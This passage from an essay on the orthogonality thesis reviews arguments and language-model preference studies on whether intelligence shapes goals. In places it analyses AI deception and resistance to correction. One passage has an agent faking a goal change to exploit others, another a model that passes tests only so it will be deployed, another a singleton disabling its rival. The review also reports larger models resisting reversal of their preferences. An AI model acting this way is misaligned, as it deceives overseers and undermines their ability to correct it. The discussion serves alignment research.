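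The third step relies on moral internalism, which in its strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must be motivated to do it. In the same survey, 41% of the specialists accepted internalism or leaned towards it, and 45% favoured the opposite view. If views on realism and internalism were independent, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). The real figure is probably lower, because Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also claim only that a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or allow that other motives can outweigh it.

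Dung argues that even strong internalism, if true, would not make a superintelligence moral. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers about right and wrong but, as an amoralist, feel no inclination to do what is right. Strong internalists don't deny that such people can exist, but they say the professor isn't making a sincere moral judgement when she calls killing wrong, perhaps because she is only reporting what others call wrong. Similarly, a superintelligence might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism would imply only that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

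He replies that the realist argument has the same fault that Müller and Cannon found in the argument for AI risk. In the second step, "discovering" moral facts means getting the answers right, which an intelligent agent might be able to do. In the third step, it means making a judgement that necessarily motivates the agent. Strong internalism makes such judgements motivating by definition, but it gives no reason to think that intelligence leads an agent to make them.

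Bostrom's replies to the idea that some beliefs motivate by themselves also apply here. If an agent could be highly intelligent without having such beliefs, the second step fails. If a mind could have no beliefs at all, or could have a desire strong enough to override them, the third step fails.

*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* has two answers to the point about stronger desires. The first is that developers train AI systems instead of programming values into them. This doesn't help, because a trained desire could be as strong as a programmed one. The second is that people have overcome instincts such as disgust by reflecting on them, and an AI that experienced pleasure would similarly see that pleasure is better than paperclips. But people who overcome their disgust at someone's harmless behaviour usually do so because they also care about fairness or about that person's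 happiness. Showing that moral beliefs can overcome any desire would require a case in which reflection overcame a desire without help from another desire.

If all three steps succeeded, every sufficiently intelligent agent would pursue what is objectively good. Häggström pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, paths can end at almost any point, but if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, they all end at the same one. There might instead be a moderate number of end points, and AI alignment would then mean starting an AI on a path to a good one. Morality itself could leave several end points if it allowed agents to break ties in different ways. The 2023 essay makes a larger concession, that a rational agent might be free to pursue either its own welfare or everyone's.

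A morally perfect superintelligence might also be bad for people. If the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, the AI would have reason to rearrange all matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström reports that Bostrom proposed a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would be used to produce pleasure. The essay accepts that if killing everyone were objectively good, the AI should do it.

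### Whether moral learning comes with general learning

The philosopher Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that the ability to learn about the world and the ability to respond to ethically important features of a situation may have a common root. If so, it would be hard to remove the second from an intelligent system without damaging the first. He doesn't claim that a superintelligence must be moral. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), he calls himself a moral realist but says that his points don't depend on realism.

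His main evidence is how children learn. An infant's environment consists largely of other people, so she has to predict what they will do. She predicts better if she can represent what they want and believe, even when she wants and believes something different. She needs the same ability to see that an action would hurt someone or that a person can't be trusted. She must also begin by trusting others, at least provisionally, because an infant who waited for proof that people were reliable would never have the experiences that could provide it.

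By their second year, children spontaneously help strangers who are struggling with a task, without reward. At three or four, they resist an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or causes undue harm. Railton also cites research on psychopaths, who tend to have poor attention and impulse control and to misjudge the likely bad consequences of their actions for themselves and others.

Railton thinks adults' moral judgements draw on the same general understanding of people. He polled his students on cases in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by causing another person's death. About 75% said one should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. In a second case, one beckons to a man across the track so that he steps in front of the trolley. This involves no physical force, but 60% to 70% still said it was wrong. In a third case, waving the five people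 off the track also causes a bystander to step onto it, and 70% to 90% approved. The students said they would trust a roommate less for pushing or beckoning, but mostly not for waving. Railton infers that they were asking what kind of person would do such a thing. He calls these informal polls "suggestive only".

Dung answers that an agent can understand morality without being motivated by it. A superintelligence might be the best moral reasoner in the world, but if its only final goal is to make paperclips, its reasoning gives it no reason to change that goal. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence brings moral knowledge, but a less complete answer to Railton, whose evidence is partly about dispositions. The toddlers understand what the stranger is trying to do, and they also help. If learning requires a disposition to cooperate, intelligent learners will tend to have one.

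Probably not every learner needs this disposition, though. An infant needs other people to teach and look after her, whereas a machine could learn a great deal by watching recordings. Railton himself suggests that machines could learn to predict people by observing them for countless hours. He also accepts that manipulative people can be quite intelligent and do well by exploiting a community that others maintain, although they could not sustain one themselves. A single AI among billions of cooperative people could do the same.

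Railton hopes that superintelligent machines would see that people are worth more to them as partners than as "peons or fodder". This is an instrumental reason for treating people well, and it would disappear if the machines no longer needed partners. His argument counts mainly against the statistical version of the orthogonality thesis, since it suggests that intelligent systems will tend to cooperate. Dung notes that the argument is strictly compatible with Bostrom's version, though if correct it would make the danger from AI much less likely.

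### Reasons to adopt a new goal

Goal-content integrity has exceptions, because adopting a new goal sometimes serves the old one. Bostrom lists four. An agent may come to value promise-keeping so that others will trust it, or delete part of its goal to save memory. It may also change its goals because other agents care what they are, or because it already wants to have different goals, as when someone wants to become compassionate. The table shows what determines the new goal in each case.

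| Reason for the change | What determines the new goal |
|---|---|
| Signalling | What potential partners want to see |
| Others' preferences | What those others want, and their power to reward or punish |
| Preferences about one's own goals | The old goal |
| Storage costs | The old goal, and the situations the agent expects to face |

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the first two cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They argue that an agent will usually change its utility function only if it expects the change to lead to better outcomes as judged by the original function, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe the change. In one example, an AI promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it.

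Suppose Alice's being nice is worth 10 paperclips to the AI, and the reward it promises her uses up 3. Once Alice has been nice, the AI gets 7 if it rewards her and 10 if it doesn't, so it won't reward her. Alice foresees this and isn't nice, so the AI gets nothing. Now suppose the AI visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise lowers its utility by the equivalent of 5 paperclips. After Alice has been nice, rewarding her is worth 7 and not rewarding her is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the AI will reward her. Alice knows this and is nice. The AI ends up with 7 paperclips' worth instead of none, which is better by its original utility function.

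Such changes can eventually defeat the goal they were meant to serve. In another example, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each agrees to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. War would leave 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while agreeing would leave no paperclips and 300 thumbtacks. By the allies' shared utility function, war is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 100 = 100 and agreeing is worth ½ × 300 = 150, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer now hates paperclips, although it consented to every change. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have made its first change in a way that ruled out any later change that would work against its original goal.

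Miller and colleagues consider these cases counterexamples to the orthogonality thesis, because a more intelligent agent understands game theory better and is more likely to make such changes. Their objection is only to what they call "strong" orthogonality, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal in every environment. Yudkowsky uses "strong" for a different claim, about how hard such agents are to create. Miller and colleagues accept that an AI much more powerful than everyone around it could keep whatever goal it had.

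Intelligence may therefore help an agent see that it should change its goal, but it doesn't determine what the new goal will be. Häggström describes a paperclip maximizer captured by a more powerful AI that can read its code and wants to preserve ecosystems. If the maximizer adopts this goal, its captor will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. The maximizer agrees because agreeing leads to more paperclips. If the captor had wanted thumbtacks, an equally intelligent maximizer would have adopted that goal instead. Häggström adds that the example may not work for an agent whose decision theory makes it resist blackmail.

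More intelligence can also remove an AI's reason to change its goal. Other agents treat the AI better because they believe its goal has changed, so it would do better still by keeping its old goal and deceiving them. If it became powerful enough to ignore them, it would need neither the change nor the deception. Intelligence may therefore affect an agent's goal most when the agent is clever enough to see the advantage of changing it, but not clever enough to fake the change or do without it.

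Miller and colleagues come closest to the determination claim in their account of extreme competition. Many AIs with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive, and any that falls slightly behind dies. Let *p* be the share of an AI's utility function it devotes to influencing others, for example by making itself a trustworthy ally. If a higher *p* brings in more resources, an AI with a *p* of 0.6 will outlast one with 0.5, then lose to one with 0.7. Unless the AIs agree to limit this competition, *p* approaches 1 and little remains of their original goals. They might all end up with nearly the same utility function.

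Even then, two equally intelligent agents could want different things. Miller and colleagues mention a case in which utility functions are either aggressive or passive. Suppose that when an aggressive AI meets a passive one, the aggressive AI gets 4 and the passive one gets 1. Two passive AIs get 2 each, and two aggressive ones fight and get nothing. If two thirds of the AIs are aggressive, an aggressive AI gets 1/3 × 4 = 4/3 on average, and a passive one gets 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3. Both kinds do equally well, so both survive in the same environment with the same intelligence.

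## Selection and training as a common cause of intelligence and goals

Competition can link intelligence to goals even if no agent decides to change what it wants. If agents with certain goals do better than others, those goals spread. If the same competition also rewards intelligence, the winners will tend to be intelligent and to share those goals. Evolution works roughly this way, and so does AI training, which strengthens whatever improves the system's score.

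### Two effects of one process

Suppose a dog breeder keeps two lines of 100 dogs each. She breeds the first for herding sheep and the second for looks. Herding takes both cleverness and an urge to chase, so 80 of the herding dogs are clever and 80 love chasing, compared with 20 and 20 in the other line. Within each line, clever dogs are no more likely than the rest to love chasing. Then 64 of the herding dogs and 4 of the others are clever and love chasing. Altogether, 68 of the 100 clever dogs love chasing, but only 32 of the 100 less clever ones do.

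The breeding produced both the dogs' cleverness and their love of chasing, but someone who knew nothing about it might think that cleverness makes dogs love chasing. A causal diagram would have arrows from the breeding to cleverness and to the love of chasing, but none between those two effects. The influence claim requires an arrow from intelligence to goals. The determination claim requires that arrow to be the only one that makes any difference to goals.

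Two experiments could distinguish these possibilities in an AI. The first raises a system's capability without changing the process that made it, for example by giving a finished system more time to think but no further training. The system's goals should stay the same if the process is only a common cause, and shift if intelligence influences them. The second experiment changes the process but holds capability fixed, for example by training two systems to the same level of skill while rewarding one for paperclips and the other for staples. If the two ended up with different final goals, the claim that intelligence determines goals would be false.

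Extra training may change an AI's skill and its goals separately, so comparing an AI with a more heavily trained successor is not equivalent to either of these experiments. Goals could also affect intelligence. An animal that enjoys exploring will learn more than one that doesn't, so its goal may make it more intelligent. Any of these causal relationships can make the statistical version of the orthogonality thesis false, but only an effect of intelligence on goals supports the influence claim.

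### Revealed and internal goals

The 2026 essay *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* bases its argument on a distinction between two kinds of goal. A revealed goal is one that an observer ascribes to a thing after seeing what has preserved or spread it. In this sense, a person has children to spread their genes, and even an ice crystal has the goal of growing. An internal goal is part of a thing's model of itself and the world. An ice crystal has no such model, so it has no internal goals.

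Evolution gives every animal the revealed goal of spreading its genes, but according to the essay this is never an animal's internal goal. Animals instead find satisfaction in things that usually lead to offspring, such as eating and mating. Their models of the world evolved for the same reason, so the essay conjectures that those models are suited to representing goals that help spread genes. For example, a model of the forest that left out berries would be little use to an animal that lived on them. On this view, selection shapes an animal's beliefs and internal goals together, and training by reward should do the same for an AI. The essay presents this as encouraging for AI alignment, because it rules out agents whose beliefs and goals could not have come from such a process.

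Selection and training may not rule out very many goals, because they act mainly on behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. If training rewards a program for passing tests, a program that likes passing tests will do well, and so will one that wants its developers' approval. So will a program that wants paperclips and has worked out that developers only use programs that pass. Training would favour all three equally, but they might act very differently once the tests were over. Similarly, evolution favoured people who enjoyed sex, and people later invented contraception.

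The essay is right that nobody should expect a trained system's goals to be a random draw from all possible goals. But by its argument, those goals depend on what the process rewarded and on which of the internal goals that fit those rewards happened to develop. A different process could produce an equally intelligent agent with different goals.

### What evolution and training reward

Heylighen explains how evolution produces values. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself from what it takes in, or it dies. Natural selection eliminates organisms that make fatal mistakes, but some organisms evolved internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill them. Donald Campbell, who studied knowledge as a product of evolution, called these mechanisms "vicarious selectors" because they stand in for natural selection. The bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry is one example.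 Even a bacterium changes direction when it senses that food is getting scarcer.

Selectors that evolved later tend to let animals anticipate events further in the future. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, while an animal that can imagine the pain avoids the bush. Heylighen denies that the selectors form a single utility function. They respond to different situations and often conflict, as when a hungry person eats without restraint and later remembers wanting to lose weight.

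This account implies that different selection would produce different values. People choose technologies for their usefulness, so Heylighen thinks that language models have no drive to survive or to dominate others. They never had to find their own electricity or compete for it. He expects them to be too eager to please their users, and he writes that humanlike reasoning does not in the least imply a humanlike desire for power. Bostrom could agree, since this means that two agents can reason similarly well but want different things. So although Heylighen rejects the orthogonality thesis, his comparison of organisms with AI counts against the determination claim.

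Heylighen rejects the thesis for language models because they learn knowledge and values from the same texts. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly not continue with "a type of motor sport", because people don't write that. Heylighen argues that a model asked to design a system for maximizing paperclip production would likewise never suggest using human flesh as raw material, because it would choose each step of its plan for being plausible rather than for leading to the most paperclips.

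This may explain why a language model would start out with something like human values, but the cause is the text it learned from, not its intelligence. If people who cared only about paperclips had written nearly all of that text, an equally good predictor would have predicted different continuations. A good predictor must also be able to continue the thoughts of fictional murderers, since human texts include them. Training that rewards results could move a system further from its texts, since such training may favour steps that few human authors would have suggested. Heylighen himself warns that a system under strong pressure to maximize one measure will tend to exploit loopholes in that measure.

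### Nick Land on means and ends

The common cause described so far doesn't favour any particular goals, because different processes may favour different ones. Nick Land thinks it does, starting from what the AI researcher Steve Omohundro called "basic AI drives", which are much the same as the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes Land's claim that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Land adds that nature has never produced a final value except through the "hypertrophy", or overgrowth, of an instrumental one.

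Pollack disagrees with Land but finds this second claim plausible. If nature is all there is, love, loyalty and the sense of justice exist because they helped our ancestors spread their genes. He also thinks Land cannot know that looking for purposes outside nature is hopeless. And if there are none, Pollack sees no reason to prefer greater intelligence to the ordinary human goals he already has.

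The claim about history, even if true, does not support the claim about real purposes. Chasing helped the wolf ancestors of sheepdogs eat, but a sheepdog will chase sheep all day without eating one. Chasing has gone from a means to an end, yet chasing sheep is not one of Omohundro's drives. A taste for sugar probably has a similar history. If evolution can turn many different means into ends, the agents it produces should have many different final goals, which fits orthogonality at least as well as Land's view that all goals converge on intelligence.

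Land also uses "instrumental" differently from Bostrom, whose instrumental goals are means that the agent itself has chosen. Wolves did not start chasing deer because they reasoned that it would spread their genes. Chasing served the wolf's revealed goal, but the wolf may always have enjoyed it for its own sake. Evolution therefore provides few clear examples of an agent's own means turning into its ends. Human life has some, such as the person who saves for retirement and becomes a miser. But it is hard to attribute this change to intelligence, because intelligence should make it easier to remember the purpose of saving.

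### The selection argument

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* turns Land's view into a prediction about competition. It claims that when agents compete and improve themselves in a complex world, those that value intelligence and keep their options open have an advantage over those with narrow goals. The essay accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality, that an agent could understand human values perfectly without adopting them, and that no argument would persuade every possible mind. It also accepts that a superintelligence might be dangerous and indifferent to whether people survive, and that a much cruder system could set off enormous failures if it had money, hacking skills and access to automated laboratories.

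The essay's reason is that a narrow goal continually burdens the agent that has it. A paperclip maximizer has to keep its concept of a paperclip usable each time its understanding of physics improves. It has to reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable, and compete with agents that have no such burdens. It must also keep caring about paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of its training, though this may not be a burden. Many people believe that they love their children because evolution favoured parents who did, and this belief doesn't make them love their children less.

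Even a small cost could be decisive if the competition lasted long enough. Christiano's calculation, in which a project with a 5% disadvantage still won 48% of the time, was about a single contest. Suppose instead that two agents start out the same size and grow round after round, but that one of them has a goal that reduces its growth factor by 1% in every round. After *n* rounds, its size as a fraction of its rival's is

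0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

After 1,000 rounds this is about 0.00004, so the rival is about 23,000 times as large. The result depends heavily on the size of the disadvantage.

| Cost per round | Relative size after 100 rounds | Relative size after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

The usual reply is that the disadvantage may be close to zero, because an agent that values growth only as a means can copy the policy of one that values it for its own sake. Suppose both agents can double their resources every round. A paperclip maximizer could use its steel to make one batch of paperclips today, or reinvest the same resources for ten rounds and make 1,024 batches. A patient maximizer therefore makes no paperclips yet, and it acts the same way and grows just as fast as the agent that values growth for its own sake. It can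 even put off deciding what counts as a paperclip in the latest physics until it is ready to make some.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that an agent can pursue knowledge and resources without valuing them for their own sake, but argues that competition also favours agents whose motives remain stable when they reflect, learn new concepts or meet surprises. This supports Land only if a desire for growth is more stable under those conditions than a desire for paperclips.

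Copying errors could give it that advantage. Suppose that in each round there is a 0.1% chance that a paperclip maximizer's successor loses the paperclip goal but keeps growing at the same rate. After 1,000 rounds, the chance that the goal has survived is only about 37%, since competition does not remove successors that have lost it. A successor that lost its desire to grow, however, would soon fall behind. But a machine could compare each copy of its goal with the original. If this reduced the chance of error to one in a million per round, the goal would have a 99.9% chance of surviving all 1,000 rounds.

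The copying strategy has another limit if the competition never ends. The paperclip maximizer can then never stop to make paperclips without falling behind, so it may postpone making them forever and behave just like an agent that values growth for its own sake. In that case, competition would determine how successful agents behave without determining their goals.

Competition may also favour intelligence less than *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* assumes. One reader of the essay pointed to ants, which are very successful without being clever. Small programs that copied themselves using very few resources, and took useful tricks from one another, might similarly crowd out a few brilliant ones. The essay's pseudonymous author, lumpenspace, replied that ants are not competing with people for control of the universe, and that if they were, people could easily change the ants'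 environment too much for them to adapt. That is a fair answer about ants, but programs could change much faster.

### A winner who ends the competition

The calculation for 1,000 rounds applies only if the competition lasts that long. Suppose the agent with the 1% handicap starts out twice as large as its rival. It stays ahead for 68 rounds, and if it can disable the rival in that time, it keeps its lead despite the handicap. Writers on AI call an agent that gains this kind of lasting control a "singleton".

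*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this possibility "the real crux" and answers that keeping permanent control would be a very hard intellectual problem. The winner would have to repair itself, police its successors and prepare for threats it could not fully predict. That gives it a reason to stay intelligent, but a paperclip maximizer can have this reason without valuing intelligence for its own sake. The essay also argues that a real neural network probably could not keep its goal from drifting. This is a better answer, although the goal need not drift towards valuing intelligence.

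The essay lists several findings that would count against its view:

- Increasingly capable models keep the literal goals of their training through major changes in their concepts.
- Systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they started with, instead of drifting towards keeping more options open.
- In complex environments, agents that aim at intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals.
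- Reflection does not usually unsettle narrow goals, in people or in AIs.

The paper adds that its view, even if correct in the long run, would be much less comforting if a singleton locked in a narrow goal before any selection could act.

These are real risks for the theory, but they mostly test whether narrow goals are stable. Land's view also requires unstable goals to move in a particular direction. If ten systems abandoned their original goals and ended up with ten unrelated new ones, that would count against him and for Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis. The essay itself predicts that the winners will direct more and more of their behaviour towards becoming more intelligent, but this cannot settle the matter, because Bostrom would expect the same of a successful paperclip maximizer.

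### The price of a separate goal

The selection argument is about the disadvantage of keeping a particular goal. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge instead discusses the disadvantage of keeping the goal separate from the rest of the agent. He distinguishes orthogonality in design, where someone could build an AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where a single AI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. His argument is only about orthogonality at runtime.

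An agent with orthogonality at runtime keeps its reward function separate from its planner and its model of the world, so anyone can replace the reward function without changing the other two. But searching for the best plan takes a lot of computation. If the agent has ten possible actions at each step and looks six steps ahead, it has a million sequences to consider before every decision.

Developers can avoid most of this work by training a system to go straight from what it observes to an action. Training takes a lot of computation, but each decision afterwards takes little. However, the resulting policy is tied to the reward used in training. In the earlier example of the fork and the workshop, an agent trained to collect paperclips might learn just two rules: go right at the fork, and take the paperclips in the workshop. If its owner now wants staples, the first rule still works but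 the second doesn't. The agent contains no reward function to replace, so the owner has to train it again. A planner with a map of the paths and the workshop would need only a new reward function.

The world model can become specialized too. Millidge gives the example of early deep Q-learning systems, which trained a neural network end to end on a single reward. Such a network learns only what helps it get that reward, and it cannot later recover the information it ignored, even if another goal requires it. An agent ready for any goal would have to store a great deal of information that its present goal never uses. Millidge therefore sees full separation as one end of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, with humans and today's powerful AI systems somewhere in between. One reader suggested that large models trained on human text can switch between most goals a person might plausibly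 have, but not all possible goals.

If training shapes intelligence and goals together, one argument for strong orthogonality is weaker. On Taylor's reading, the strong thesis adds the length of a goal's description to the length of a program for intelligence. That sum makes sense if the intelligence is a separate part that can be reused with another goal. In a policy that a system has learned directly, skill and goal are mixed together, and turning a brilliant paperclip maker into a brilliant staple maker may take far more than a description of a staple. The sum might still be right for some slow agent with separate parts, but it would be a poor estimate for the efficient agents that developers prefer to build.

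It doesn't refute the strong thesis, though, because switching goals can be hard even if neither goal is harder to have. Developers could train one system for paperclips and another for staples, and there is no obvious reason why either should be harder to train. Yudkowsky's version compares an agent that wants paperclips with one that makes them for pay, and both could use the same efficient, specialized skills. To refute the thesis, a critic must show that wanting paperclips in particular puts an agent at a disadvantage. The 1% loss per round would be such a disadvantage if no design could avoid it, but an agent that can copy its rival's policy may avoid nearly all of it.

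None of this affects weak orthogonality, because an agent can be possible even if it takes a lot of resources to run, is unlikely to result from training, or is certain to lose a long competition. Several readers made this point to Millidge, who agreed that he needed a better name than "orthogonality" for his subject and suggested "well factoredness".

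## What language models show about capability and values

Language models provide some evidence about how intelligence and values are related in real systems, because researchers can retrain them, offer them choices and compare many models at different levels of capability. However, they do not contain a separate utility function that researchers could replace. Most studies measure capability by scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, which are a rough measure of intelligence in Bostrom's sense.

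### A fair test of the determination claim

With language models, researchers could vary capability and training separately within a single experiment. Suppose they collect two huge sets of texts that differ only in who wrote them, people who love paperclips or people who love staples. They train a small model and a large model on each set, and check that models of the same size are equally capable. Then they ask all four models, many times, whether they would rather make paperclips or staples. The table gives invented results, as the percentage of answers in favour of paperclips.

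| What is true | Paperclip texts, small model | Paperclip texts, large model | Staple texts, small model | Staple texts, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability determines values | 60 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Capability influences values | 70 | 90 | 20 | 50 |
| Only the texts matter | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |

If the two large models reliably differed, the determination claim would be false. The influence claim is about the difference between a small model and a large one trained on the same texts.

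That second comparison is hard to make with the models that companies release. A newer model usually differs from an older one in size, training text, and post-training, the later stage in which a company shapes a model's behaviour with examples and feedback. Any of these could change its values. Researchers could avoid the problem by training models of several sizes in the same way.

They would still have to infer the models' values from their choices, and skill at choosing is one of the things that capability improves.

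### Forced choices between outcomes

The best-known evidence that values change with capability comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They tested 23 language models on a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, labeled A and B, and it had to choose the one it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

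They then looked for utilities that fitted the answers. In their formula, the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ², and the model chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility at the time. The probability that it chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If a kayak has a mean of 1, $10 has a mean of 0 and both variances are ½, this gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time. If no set of utilities predicts the answers well, the model's preferences are not coherent.

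The fitted utilities predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately. Circular preferences were also rarer in more capable models, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of the sampled trios of outcomes were circular. More capable models gave gambles utilities closer to the average utility of the prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

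Mazeika and colleagues could also predict an outcome's utility from a network's internal activity, using a linear formula that worked better in larger models. This suggests that the utilities are represented inside the network and aren't only an observer's summary of its choices. It doesn't prove that they affect those choices, since a network can contain information that it doesn't use.

Later studies found a similar pattern. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. These utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models and made each one start on the task it had chosen. When the models chose between questions to answer, circular preferences (such as A over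 B, B over C and C over A) were rarer in more capable models (correlation −0.67).

When a model's preferences become more coherent, their form changes, but it is unclear how much their content does. In the formula, doubling the gap between two means has the same effect as halving both standard deviations. A model whose preferences have become stronger therefore behaves just like one that has the same preferences as before but makes fewer mistakes.

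Some of those mistakes have nothing to do with values. Several of the weaker models in *AI Revealed Preferences* often chose an option because of its position on the page. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation for questions weakened only slightly, to −0.60. But for a second set of choices, between pieces of professional work, it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. They prefer the results for all models, arguing that a circle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for measuring how consistently models choose, but choices based on position are little evidence of what a model values.

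*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that the inconsistencies in models' choices form patterns that a single ranking with random noise cannot explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options stay the same. If a model switches between several rankings, it has no single utility function for its capability to determine.

### A harder test of coherence

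A utility function that fits a fixed list of choices may fail to predict new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) therefore took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote gradually better and worse versions of each, as one might vary a generator's quality from poor to excellent. This gave them 100 "ladders" of seven statements, with the original in the middle. One language model wrote the ladders, and a different one checked that each step up was an improvement.

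They then compared every statement on a ladder with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose the ladder's statement at least as often after each step up. A model fails if it chooses the original over another statement in 50% of trials but chooses an improved version over that same statement in only 48%.

On average across 16 configurations of ten models, only 59.5% of these seven-step comparisons passed. Yet when the models compared two statements from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier research overstated how coherent models are.

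The test is strict, though, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 8% chance of going the wrong way, about 61% of the comparisons would pass. A curve that never changed direction accounted for 93% of the variation in the models' choices. So both studies may describe models with fairly orderly preferences and many small errors.

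They disagree more clearly about capability. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that passed for the six models Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning before each answer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
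| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model was more coherent than the largest in both conditions. Llama-3.1-8B, a much less capable model, scored 60.0, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

This does not prove that capability makes no difference. Developers often produce a small model by "distillation", training it to imitate a larger one, so small and large models often differ in how they were trained as well as in size. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation might make models more coherent. Six of their 16 configurations also came from the GPT-5.4 family, so the sample is rather narrow.

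Turning on reasoning comes closer to a fair test because it gives the same trained model more time to think. Five of the six models became more coherent, which is some evidence that capability affects the form of a model's preferences. The evidence is imperfect because the researchers changed the prompt at the same time. It also doesn't show whether thinking longer changed which outcomes the models preferred.

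Post-training may matter more than size or reasoning. After only the first stage of training, GLM-4.5 passed 10.1% of the comparisons, compared with 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers had to infer the unfinished model's choices from the probabilities it gave to each answer, but the gap is much larger than any in the table.

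### Why capable models agree with one another

Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of utilities have the same pattern and −1 when they have opposite patterns. Of the evidence from language models, this looks the most favourable to the idea that final goals converge as intelligence rises.

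Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, because developers train large models on much the same texts. If so, more capable models reproduce the values in their training texts more accurately. Models trained on the same texts would become more alike as they improved, while a model trained on the writing of paperclip lovers would grow less like one trained on the writing of staple lovers. Capability would then affect a model's values, but this would count against the claim that intelligence determines them.

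Some of the agreement may also come from better measurement. Suppose the true utilities of any two models have a correlation of 0.8. If random errors account for half of the variation in each model's measured utilities, the measured correlation will be only 0.4. If errors account for 5%, it will be 0.76, and the models will seem to have converged even though their values have not changed.

Instrumental convergence could also explain some of the agreement, since the outcomes include receiving $500,000 and receiving ten terabytes of cloud storage. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models increasingly valued some outcomes as steps towards others. Larger models were also more opposed to having their preferences reversed in future, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument about goal-content integrity.

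Post-training is another shared source of values for models. Companies train their models to be polite and helpful assistants, and Wang and colleagues cite an argument that current methods penalize diversity and reward answers most people would accept.

Some of the values found in capable models make it hard to accept that these models agree because they have discovered what is good, as a believer in moral facts might say. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o's choices implied trading roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, though asking the model directly about this preference may produce a denial.

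The agreement has exceptions. Larger models generally disliked outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, but some capable models favoured them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, a typical pair of models had a correlation of about 0.79 in their preferences between types of question, but only 0.5 to 0.6 in their preferences between types of professional work, where several pairs had almost no correlation or a slightly negative one. Strong models tended to agree most with other strong models, and weak ones with other weak ones. Wang and colleagues point out that this could be because some preferences emerge with capability or because the two groups had different training.

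### Choices and conduct

Most of these studies record a model's answers when nothing depends on them. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman tried to make models work harder by offering them outcomes they preferred, and found no reliable effect. The models may not have wanted the outcomes they ranked highly, may not have believed the offers, or may already have been doing their best. In any case, utilities that predict 94% of a model's answers may predict little about its other behavior.

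Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by giving the models' choices consequences. In one experiment, a model had to choose between a shorter and a longer version of a task and then complete the one it chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing 20 or 40 words, and others were creative, such as writing 20 or 40 crossword clues. When tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of writing, the models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones.

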